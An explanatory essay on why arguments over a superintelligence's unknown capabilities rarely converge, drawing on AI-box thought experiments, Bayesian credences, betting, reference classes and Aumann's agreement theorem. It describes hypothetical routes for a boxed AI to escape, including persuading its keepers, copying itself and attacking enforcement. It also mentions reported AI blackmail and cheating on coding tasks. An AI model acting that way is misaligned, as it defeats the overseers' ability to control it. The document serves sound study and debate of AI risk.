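# Why debates about the unknown capabilities of superintelligence rarely converge, and what anecdotes and thought experiments contribute

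## What are people disagreeing about when they argue over what a superintelligence could do?

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some companies are trying to build one, but nobody has succeeded. Researchers and their critics have argued for more than twenty years over what such a system could do. Much of the argument concerns unknown capabilities, which are powers that people attribute to a superintelligence although nobody can say how they would work. Believers cannot describe these powers in detail, since a power they could describe would no longer be unknown, and doubters have no system on which to run experiments. Both sides therefore rely on subjective probabilities, stories and imagined cases.

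In two recurring examples, the builders of a very capable AI keep it "in a box", a sealed computer with no network connection, while they work out whether to trust it.

One example is the argument over whether a superintelligence could use unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer. The believer points out that the builders have blocked only the channels they know about, such as cables, radio and sound, and that a mind with a better grasp of physics might know of another. The doubter answers that a computer with a fixed supply of energy can have only limited effects outside its walls, and that physicists understand those effects very well. The believer replies that nobody can prove something physically impossible, only impossible under some model of physics. The doubter accepts this, but says the model has held up so well that it is very unlikely to fail in just the way the machine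 needs. They now agree that escape is conceivable but disagree about how unlikely it is.

The other example concerns psychology, and here the box has one opening, a text channel to the people in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, wrote out the exchange in the form he kept meeting it. The doubter sees no danger in a sealed machine that can only talk. The believer replies that the machine would talk its way out, because humans are not secure. "I can always just say no", says the doubter, who cannot imagine any sentence that would change that. The believer's answer is that the machine would make the doubter want to say yes. (Yudkowsky, who went on to become one of the best-known writers on AI risk, then offered to play the machine himself, in what people now call the AI-box game.)

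Each side of this exchange skips a step. The doubter concludes that no such sentence exists because he cannot imagine one. The believer argues that a superintelligence could probably take over a human mind because it thinks faster and better than a human, but that advantage may not be enough. Part of this gap has since become testable. In a study described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), an AI obtained larger charitable donations from people than professional canvassers did. However, those people were giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is a much smaller concession than doing something they had sworn not to do.

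### Plans that nobody would recognise

Yudkowsky later stated the believer's position more precisely. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when humans cannot effectively list or search the options open to it there. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site with much of his thinking about AI, uses chess to explain one way this happens. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its opponents could not predict every move, but they knew all the rules and could follow afterwards how it had beaten them.

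Strong uncontainability also requires that the agent know facts its observers lack and that its best plans depend on those facts, so that the observers would not recognise such a plan as workable even if someone showed it to them. Yudkowsky's illustration is a person of the 10th century guessing how people of the 20th might cool a house. This person has sensible ideas, such as building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room, but more time or cleverness alone would not lead them to air conditioning. An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, and because electricity can drive a compressor. Even with the exact blueprint, a 10th-century observer would have no reason to expect the machine to produce cold air until somebody explained pressure, temperature and electric power.

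If a superintelligence is strongly uncontainable, then failing to find a way out after a careful search is poor evidence that the box is secure, because the searchers could have seen a way out without recognizing it. This reasoning gives the idea its strength, but it also irritates doubters, because believers cannot produce a way out either, and the same reasoning could be used to defend a belief in ways out that do not exist.

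Yudkowsky accepts that even a very clever agent may be containable in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. He adds a half-joking exception in which the program uses some of its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Any computer running a game is part of the real world, which is a far richer domain than the game. Surprise is also a poor sign of superior intelligence. A program may search possibilities that humans handle badly and find something nobody expected, while being worse than a human overall. According to the same Arbital entry, most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit that description.

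Yudkowsky argues both for and against strong uncontainability. In its favour, he cites the richness of some domains, especially human psychology, where much is unmapped and the exploits found so far have often been surprising. He also argues that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, even though both consisted of the same species, and asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* has readers consider what would have happened if people in the 10th century had tried to set an upper bound on 20th-century technology.

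He argues against strong uncontainability by citing domains that people do seem to know. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and understand the underlying molecular behaviour, so no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. His other counterargument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe looks empty although other civilisations have had ample time to spread through it. The emptiness would be harder to explain if physics held a surprise such as faster-than-light travel, so he counts it as weak evidence that even the most powerful agents have limits.

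The richness argument matters most for psychology, where nobody has anything close to a systematic catalog of what people will fall for, while the precision of existing knowledge matters most for physics. The argument from history is supposed to cover both, but it is probably weaker for physics than it first appears, because people in the 10th century had no tested theory of heat or electricity that could have been proved wrong.

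Yudkowsky left open whether a superintelligence could be contained. He supposed that its builders do everything right and give it no rich output channel, which more or less removes human psychology as a factor. He then asked for the highest probability they could reasonably assign to having truly contained it: "Is it more like 20% or 80%?" Even 80% would leave a one-in-five chance that containment fails.

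### Credences and what moves them

A figure like that 20% is a credence, a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. The credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account is their prior. How far the evidence should move them depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins these quantities, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

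posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a credence of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, a credence of about 43%. The positive result more than doubles the doctor's credence that the patient is sick, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

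The rule also shows how far apart the two answers about the box are. A credence of 20% is odds of 1:4 and a credence of 80% is odds of 4:1, so moving someone from 20% to 80% takes evidence that is sixteen times as probable if the box holds as if it leaks. A doctor can get priors and likelihood ratios from hospital records, but there are no such records for boxed superintelligences, so people who argue about them have to supply both numbers by judgement.

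People in these debates mostly offer each other thought experiments and anecdotes instead of records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes thought experiments as "devices of the imagination used to investigate the nature of things". More exactly, a thought experiment is an imagined case that someone reasons through to a result and then offers as a reason to believe something. The 10th-century householder is an example. An anecdote is a report of one or a few events that happened, or that someone says happened, collected without a method that would show how typical they are.

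A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. *Double crux*, which describes a Center for Applied Rationality technique for working through disagreements, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in it, the other thinks there are none, and either would change their mind about safety if they turned out to be wrong about the crocodiles. So they can stop debating safety and go and look. Convergence is the narrowing of the gap between people's credences as they share evidence and arguments, and these two can expect it soon. The two people arguing about unknown physics can't, because neither can say what evidence to look for.

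### Possible, findable, wanted

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes two common outlooks. One is that a chimpanzee has little hope of comprehending human powers, so humans should expect to do no better with a superintelligence. The other is that the laws that constrain humans will also constrain a superintelligence, and even a more refined physics very likely won't overturn the laws already known. People treat these as rival answers, but both could be true, since a superintelligence could discover things humans can't foresee within the limits set by natural law.

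Some of the disagreement is about what is physically possible. Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, a standard objection included in *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But this settles little until someone works out how much those laws allow. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares try to do this for speed of thought. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

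Physics can also limit what a superintelligence could do. *The Power of Intelligence*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, bases its argument on chaos: in some systems, small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and even a large improvement in measurement extends the forecast only slightly. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic in this way, which Heninger and Johnson think likely though unproven, then even a superintelligence could not predict a person well enough for precise, long-term control. A commenter replied that a good pinball player does not forecast the ball's whole path, but keeps it where the flippers can reach. The reply seems correct but limited. It implies that chaos is a bigger obstacle for a machine that must plan a whole conversation in advance than for one that can watch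 its listener and adjust.

Whether something is possible is a different question from whether a superintelligence would find it, because many possible things can't be worked out from the information available. Suppose the password to the box is the name of an employee's first cat, and the machine has only a week of chat with that employee to go on. A correct first guess is physically possible, but the chat contains almost no information about the cat, so even a superintelligence could not work out the name from it.

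Believers answer that data usually contain more information than people suppose. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to general relativity, which careful thinkers could tell was correct before the 1919 eclipse photographs because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They concede that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since it would sometimes have to wait for results. But they expect the wait to matter much less than intuition suggests, because a better mind can design quicker tests, run many at once, or do without them. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, accepts that such methods could bring very large speed-ups but doubts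 that they would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes assuming something less mysterious than a superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and estimating how long they would need to develop one well-defined technology. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. But their failure would not show that a superintelligence would fail, because a believer could still say that it would use facts the expert-level AIs lack, which is strong uncontainability again. Epoch AI claims only that a negative result would help identify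 cruxes, which is fair.

People also disagree about what a superintelligence would do, which depends on its goals. Kraus separates the question of whether developers can give an AI the aims they intend from the question of whether an AI with the wrong aims could defeat humanity, and treats both as open. A person may think that a superintelligence could escape any confinement but would never want to, or that it would want to escape but couldn't. Claims about unknown capabilities concern only what is possible and what a superintelligence would find, so evidence about its intentions can't settle them.

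## Can a claim that nobody can yet test be given a probability, or be refuted?

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens, such as the share of coin tosses that come up heads. Giving a superintelligence a 20% chance of escaping from a sealed computer means nothing on this interpretation, because nobody has a series of sealed superintelligences to count. Other first-time events raise the same problem. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon estimated a 70% chance of survival although there were no earlier operations of that kind to count.

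The surgeon's figure makes more sense as a report of how strongly he expected the patient to live. In *Truth and probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) proposed measuring a degree of belief, or credence, by the odds at which a person would accept a bet. In the simplest version, a ticket pays £1 if the machine escapes and nothing if it doesn't. Someone equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 20p has a 20% credence in escape. Bets can also show that credences are inconsistent. Someone who is 60% confident that the box will leak and 60% confident that it will hold would pay £1.20 for the two tickets and get back £1 whatever happened, losing 20p.

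According to *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*, Ramsey saw little use in telling people how strongly they ought to believe something unless one could also measure how strongly they did. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar account of probability as degree of belief, but he denied that there was any other kind, while Ramsey conceded that coins and dice might have an objective probability. The subjective and objective interpretations may not be rivals, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests treating them as analyses of different concepts. For a machine that nobody has built, though, only the subjective concept is available.

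### Bets that nobody can collect

A bet measures someone's credence in a claim only if both sides can agree afterwards who won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* say that a bet on an unverifiable claim can't elicit anyone's probability for it, which leaves the betting account of probability incomplete. Many claims about unknown capabilities come close to being unverifiable. Bets on what a superintelligence could do can't be settled if nobody builds one. Even if one is built and escapes confinement, the bettors may never learn whether it used unknown physics or exploited a technician's carelessness.

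Payment is also a problem, because many believers expect an escape to end in human extinction, or at least in a world where money no longer matters. Two people discussed this in 2026 in comments on a forum copy of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which attacks the case for AI catastrophe. The believer pointed out that winnings would be worthless after the event, so the doubter would have to pay first and get the money back later, with interest and winnings, if the world was still normal. The doubter agreed and proposed paying $1,000 immediately. The believer would return $2,000 at the end of 2034, scaled up by the growth in global stocks over that period.

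The doubter put human extinction this century at much less than 1%, but guessed that there was a 25% chance the believer would fail to repay for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving stock growth aside, a lender who expects a 25% chance of default needs a repayment of at least 1/0.75, or 1.33 times the loan. A borrower who thinks there is a probability p that money will be worthless by the repayment date should agree to repay at most 1/(1 − p) times the loan. These terms overlap only if p is above 25%. A believer at 20% and a doubter at under 1% therefore can't agree on a bet, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, because the doubter's terms mostly reflect the risk that a stranger won't repay.

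Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against outcomes. Over many forecasts, it should rain on about 20% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain. Statisticians call this calibration, and it is an imperfect check. According to the same encyclopedia, one set of credences can be better calibrated than another that gives higher probabilities to everything true and lower ones to everything false. Claims about superintelligence cannot be checked against a similar series of outcomes, and a single result may provide very little evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. If humanity survives to 2100, an outcome to which the sceptics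 gave 99.9% and the worried group 75%, the likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favour will be only about 1.3. Extinction would favour the worried group by 250 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

### Choosing the precedents

A forecaster who has no record of something can use the record of similar things, and statisticians call a set of such things a reference class. This is difficult for a superintelligence because it resembles several sets of things.

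Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a chance from few cases. If something happened in s out of n past cases, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that it will happen in the next one. Suppose a doubter counts 100 major new technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. The rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. Suppose a believer treats a superintelligence as a new and more capable species, and counts ten cases in which such a species spread into a weaker one's territory. If the weaker species went extinct in seven of them, the rule gives 8/12, or about 67%. Both counts are invented, but better counts would not make the estimates agree, because the two people are counting different things. The groups in Lohn's example also had different precedents in mind. The worried group gave weight to higher intelligences having driven lesser ones to extinction, while the sceptics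 felt that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The forum commenters had the same difficulty. The doubter compared a dominant AI to the richest person alive, whose $765 billion came to about half a percent of the value of all listed companies. On that basis, the doubter thought it safe to put the chance that any one person or AI agent would outweigh all the others within ten years below 0.001%. Another commenter compared it instead to the genus *Homo*, whose members were cleverer than other animals for a long time before *Homo sapiens* suddenly came to dominate them. The doubter then asked whether humans really are more powerful than all other organisms together, since they account for only 0.7% of the power consumption of living things. The other commenter had meant the power to change the world according to one's preferences, so the two disagreed about what the example was evidence of.

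Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* sets two conditions for predicting from a reference class. There must be only one defensible choice of class, and the new case must resemble the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. Estimating when you will finish your holiday shopping meets both conditions, because this year's shopping is no more unusual than any other year's. A superintelligence fails both whichever class one picks, so the rule excludes both the extinct species that believers cite and the harmless technologies that doubters cite.

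Kraus makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is harder to handle than nuclear weapons because, for example, bombs don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus treats this as one more analogy, which someone could counter by arguing that nuclear weapons came from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants.

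The two boxes from the start of the debate are no easier to classify. A sealed computer is a system whose designers believe it is secure, and many such systems have turned out to be insecure. But an escape through unknown physics also requires a well-tested theory to fail in one particular, convenient way, and predictions of that kind hardly ever come true.

### Some method nobody has thought of

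Builders who can't find a suitable precedent can list the ways an agent could escape its restrictions and estimate the probability of each. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives such a list in setting out an argument that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent would fail by default. The agent could work through people and organisations, build tools or copies of itself that the restrictions don't cover, or attack whatever enforces the restrictions. It could also do something nobody foresaw, because physicists have no complete theory of fundamental physics and nobody knows everything that follows from the known laws.

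Philosophers call that last entry, "some method I have not thought of", a catch-all hypothesis. A list without it is almost certainly incomplete, but its probability can exceed that of everything else on the list combined. If the builders give each of the three named routes a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. Adding a catch-all of 0.1% barely changes that total, while adding one of 40% raises it to about 43%.

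Evidence doesn't determine the probability either. To apply Bayes' rule, the builders need to know how probable their evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. They can estimate how likely a security audit would be to miss a bad cable, but not how likely it would be to miss a method they can't describe.

Suppose a researcher finds a fourth route, and the builders block it. They now have a reason to lower the catch-all's probability, because one fewer method is unknown, and a reason to raise it, because a list that had looked complete was not. Which reason is stronger depends on how many more routes the builders thought there might be, which is what they were trying to estimate. They could give every entry on the list an equal share, but the answer would depend on how they wrote the list. With four entries the catch-all gets 25%, and if they split "working through people" into bribery,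 blackmail and persuasion it gets about 17%. They could also ask how often such lists have been incomplete in the past, but they would again have to choose a reference class.

Doubters also have a catch-all, though believers mention it less often. An escape plan may run into an obstacle nobody has thought of, as most complicated plans do, and physics we don't yet know could prevent an escape as well as allow one.

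Kovarik and colleagues explain why it would be hard to build a mathematical model that avoids these problems. A model for judging an argument has to include whatever the argument depends on. If Bob says that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, nobody can judge his argument with a model in which the Moon is stationary. Similarly, a model for judging the catch-all has to allow for events that the agent's designer didn't know were possible. For a rigorous result, experts must also be able to find the agent's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. The real world meets the first requirement but not the second, and the problems that mathematicians can solve usually meet only the second. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether AI will cause extinction, but they suggest that scientists might be unable to establish with current methods whether the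 danger is real.

### Giving a range instead of a number

Someone who finds a single figure too precise can give a range, such as a 1% to 50% probability of escape. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. Bayes' rule then applies to every number in the range. Evidence that is three times as probable if the AI can escape the box as if it can't raises 1% to about 3% and 50% to 75%, so the range is wider even though the person has learned something. If someone starts from complete ignorance, with a range of 0 to 100%, no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow it.

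Someone who gives a wide range of probabilities can also hold a very firm opinion. The doubter in the forum exchange defended the 0.001% figure by pointing out that a person can put a probability anywhere between 10^-100 and 10^-10, a range of ninety orders of magnitude, and still be sure that the event is extremely unlikely. That is correct, but a believer will want to know how the doubter chose the upper end.

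Lohn's brief proposes giving a claim two scores. Belief measures the evidence for the claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two faces can't give a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you guess from the faces you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three faces you haven't seen, and it would close if you looked at them.

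For AI risk, he records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get an ordinary probability, he leaves out the ignorance and divides C by C + N. With suitable numbers, the two groups that differed by a factor of 250 can have the same Belief. The last row of the table, which is not from the brief, shows the same numbers converted by another common rule that splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes.

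| | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| C, evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| N, evidence against catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| I, ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility, 1 − N | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability, C/(C + N) | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability if ignorance splits evenly, C + I/2 | 0.2505 | 0.4995 |

If these numbers were right, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, and they would do better to discuss the case against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but he expects the real groups to differ in Belief as well, given the precedents that persuaded them. A pair of numbers like 0.1% and 25% can't show whether they do, but asking each expert one or two more questions could.

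The last row shows how much the result depends on the conversion rule. When the ignorance is split evenly, the same two opinions differ by a factor of two instead of 250. Combining experts' opinions raises a similar difficulty. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32, because ignorance remains only where both experts are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. If the rest is certainty that catastrophe won't happen, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a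 Plausibility of 0.32.

A critic can therefore object that the extra numbers only move the dispute from the probability of an escape to the size of our ignorance, which nobody can measure. Lohn concedes most of this. He describes Belief and Plausibility, like probability, as attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and says that their main purpose is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly. By that modest standard the scheme seems worthwhile, because it distinguishes "I have good evidence that the box would hold" from "I know of no way out", while a bare 1% could stand for either.

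### The charge that believers can't be proved wrong

Some doubters object to arguing about probabilities at all, because they think a claim that no observation could count against doesn't deserve one. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something an observer could in principle see.

Barnett and colleagues make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, and they think the book offers parables and analogies where it needs evidence. They want a theory with testable consequences for the systems that come before superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence. The book's theory is that current training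 methods give AIs alien preferences that nobody can predict. When critics point out that chatbots are mostly friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained them to act friendly, so the friendliness reveals little about the chatbots' actual preferences.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, but a plot is still implausible without specific evidence. They also call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science", saying that the two did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave well, and afterwards maintained that their theory had been compatible with all of it.

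Most of this concerns what an AI would want, not what it could do. The complaint applies more strongly to unknown capabilities, because believers in strong uncontainability say in advance that nobody will recognise the AI's method.

The charge that the theory can't be tested is in some tension with another claim by Barnett and colleagues. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, although the theory would most naturally predict that they would. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly, and if it doesn't, the chatbots' good behavior is no evidence against it. Perhaps the fairest reading is that Yudkowsky and Soares have to choose between these two versions of the theory, and can avoid the bad result only by choosing the one that nobody can test.

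Defenders of the book reply that the theory is about systems that don't exist yet. In the forum post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. notes that no known model could take over the world or survive without human help, and that a model that can't succeed has little reason to try. Good behaviour from such a model is therefore about equally probable whether the theory is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Running the decisive test would also be reckless. Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should empirically test the hypothesis that AI might cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it is false.

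Yudkowsky had answered a charge of this type more than a year before the Mechanize essay. In his dialogue, the spokesman for an investment scheme boasts that every investor so far has got back 144% of their money after two years. He says that expecting the same return for the next investors is empirical, and that warning the scheme will collapse at some unknown date is unfalsifiable. His opponent answers that predicting future payouts from past ones also requires a theory, here that the manager is honest, and that nobody has observed the manager's honesty either.

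The opponent then gives a simpler example. One person thinks that a coin is fair and another thinks that it always lands heads. A single tail would refute the second theory, but no sequence of tosses could strictly refute the first. This difference is no reason to assume that every coin you find in the street always lands heads. To extend the example, suppose the coin lands heads ten times in a row. That result is 1,024 times as probable if the coin always lands heads, so anyone who began with even odds should by then have almost abandoned the idea that it is fair. A theory can therefore lose nearly all its credibility without being refuted, if it makes some observations less likely than its rival does.

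The dialogue is less successful as a reply to Barnett and colleagues, who have their own theory of why training works and are not just extending a trend. Natural selection could shape human motives only indirectly, through genes, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. They think this gives developers far more control over an AI's motives than evolution had over ours. They may be wrong, but this is the kind of argument about how the world works that Yudkowsky wants people to have.

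Null results may be weak evidence against a theory, but believers who count positive results in its favour can't ignore them. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct by existing AI systems, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and say the list is just what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues find all six distinctly human, while S.K. points to models' odd fixation on spirals as a drive that people struggle to explain. Suppose some misconduct has a 40% chance of turning up in a test if the theory is true, and a 10% chance if a rival theory is true. If it turns up, the odds on the theory against its rival quadruple. If it doesn't, they fall to two-thirds (0.6/0.9) of what they were. A believer who lowers the 40% to make that fall smaller also makes the rise smaller.

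Some people on the believers' side accept part of the criticism. One commenter discussing an earlier version, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, defended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* but agreed that it would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

Doubters who say "it will never manage that" are in a similar position. In principle, a single escape would refute "no superintelligence will ever get out", while no number of years without an escape would refute "some superintelligence could". But nobody has a superintelligence, so neither claim can be tested yet. Even an escape might not settle a dispute over unknown methods, because doubters could always say the machine must have used a known one.

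A claim about what an AI could do can become testable when it names a specific task. The fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still open when the book came out. Mathematicians can check a proof, so a single correct proof by an AI would refute the claim that no AI will ever find one. The fictional AI also invents microscopic self-replicating factories, a capability that nobody has been able to check.

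### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, it matters which side has the burden of proof. Doubters often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that the prior for an unheard-of power should be low and only a very high likelihood ratio should make anyone believe in it. Believers answer that the extraordinary claim is that people could build something far more intelligent than themselves and keep it locked up. Each side calls the other's view extraordinary, and what counts as extraordinary depends on the reference class.

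Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of whom discussed the risks of AI. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues wonder whether the pessimists felt they had to argue at greater length, as people do when they think the burden of proof is theirs. But the difference is small, and longer arguments might just reflect a more complicated position.

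Two of the guests place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, so anyone who expects this one to be different must explain why. By that standard, the builders only have to expect that defences will keep up as they have before. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, compares such control to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. His standard requires the builders to guarantee safety, which nobody can do for any complicated program.

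Part of this disagreement comes from confusing what to believe with what to do. An aircraft maker has to show that a new aeroplane is safe before it carries passengers, but this requirement doesn't imply that the aeroplane will probably crash. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. A doubter who puts the chance of escape at 1% could therefore support strict confinement without believing that the machine would get out. But the calculation doesn't justify an estimate of 50%, because high stakes don't make an escape more likely. It also does little to settle whether very expensive precautions are worth taking, such as the worldwide halt to superintelligence research that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

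Kraus thinks it was premature for Yudkowsky to tell a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. He also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The lack of a decisive test seems to weaken extreme estimates the most, because a credence of 99.5% or 0.001% requires very strong evidence. The doubter who gave the 0.001% figure admitted that it was just a guess.

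Lohn allocates the burden of proof differently, by assessing the evidence that something will happen separately from the evidence that it won't. In his example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has a Belief of 80% in his guilt and 0% in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, her testimony isn't evidence either way. Likewise, a bad argument that the machine would escape isn't evidence that the box is secure, nor is a flaw in the argument for the box's security evidence that the machine would escape. The remainder, which the evidence supports neither way, is counted as ignorance, and for unknown capabilities it is likely to be most of the total.

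## Why does shared evidence not bring reasonable people together?

When a believer and a doubter tell each other how likely they think an escape is, each learns something, because the other has presumably read and thought about different things. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that their credences must be equal if two conditions hold, even if neither person knows what the other's evidence is. First, they must have the same prior, which here means the credence they would hold before getting any private information. Second, their present credences must be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

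### Two people with the same prior

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial, and the proof is short. Suppose an outsider has the same prior as Alice and Bob but knows only what is common knowledge between them. If it is common knowledge that Alice's credence is 30%, then her credence would be 30% on any private evidence the outsider thinks she might have. The outsider's own credence is a weighted average of those possible credences, so it is also 30%. By the same reasoning, if Bob's credence were commonly known to be 50%, the outsider's would have to be 50%. The outsider can't have both credences, so Alice's and Bob's can't differ if both are common knowledge.

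Let P be everything the outsider considers possible, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the pieces of P that Alice could tell apart. Her credence in the claim A is q on every piece, so p(A and Pⱼ) = q × p(Pⱼ). Adding up the pieces gives p(A and P) = q × p(P), so the outsider's credence in A is also q.

Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely cases, and the claim is true in cases 1 and 4. Alice learns whether the case is among the first two or the last two, while Bob learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob can't rule out case 3, in which Alice would not know his credence, so their credences aren't common knowledge.

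Alice and Bob can resolve this disagreement by telling each other their estimates. Bob says "a third", which Alice already knew, so she still says "a half". In case 3, his announcement would have shown her that the claim was false, and she would have said "zero". Because she didn't change her answer, Bob can rule out case 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that a lack of time to finish such an exchange mostly doesn't explain why the theorem fails to describe real arguments. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their credences, they will be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%, however much each of them knows.

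His proof tracks the average of the squared credence over all the situations that the prior allows. Learning tends to push credences towards 0 or 1, which raises this average, and every message sent while the two still disagree raises it by more than δε². Since the average can't exceed 1, their disagreement must eventually end. Computing what to say is harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson gives a procedure that people with limited computing power could use to imitate perfect Bayesians, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that is about 262,000 for the same settings, and he concedes that the procedure isn't practical.

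Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Aaronson points out that two people who ignored all their evidence and said 50% would agree before exchanging a word. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists as an open question under what conditions the estimate two people agree on is approximately correct.

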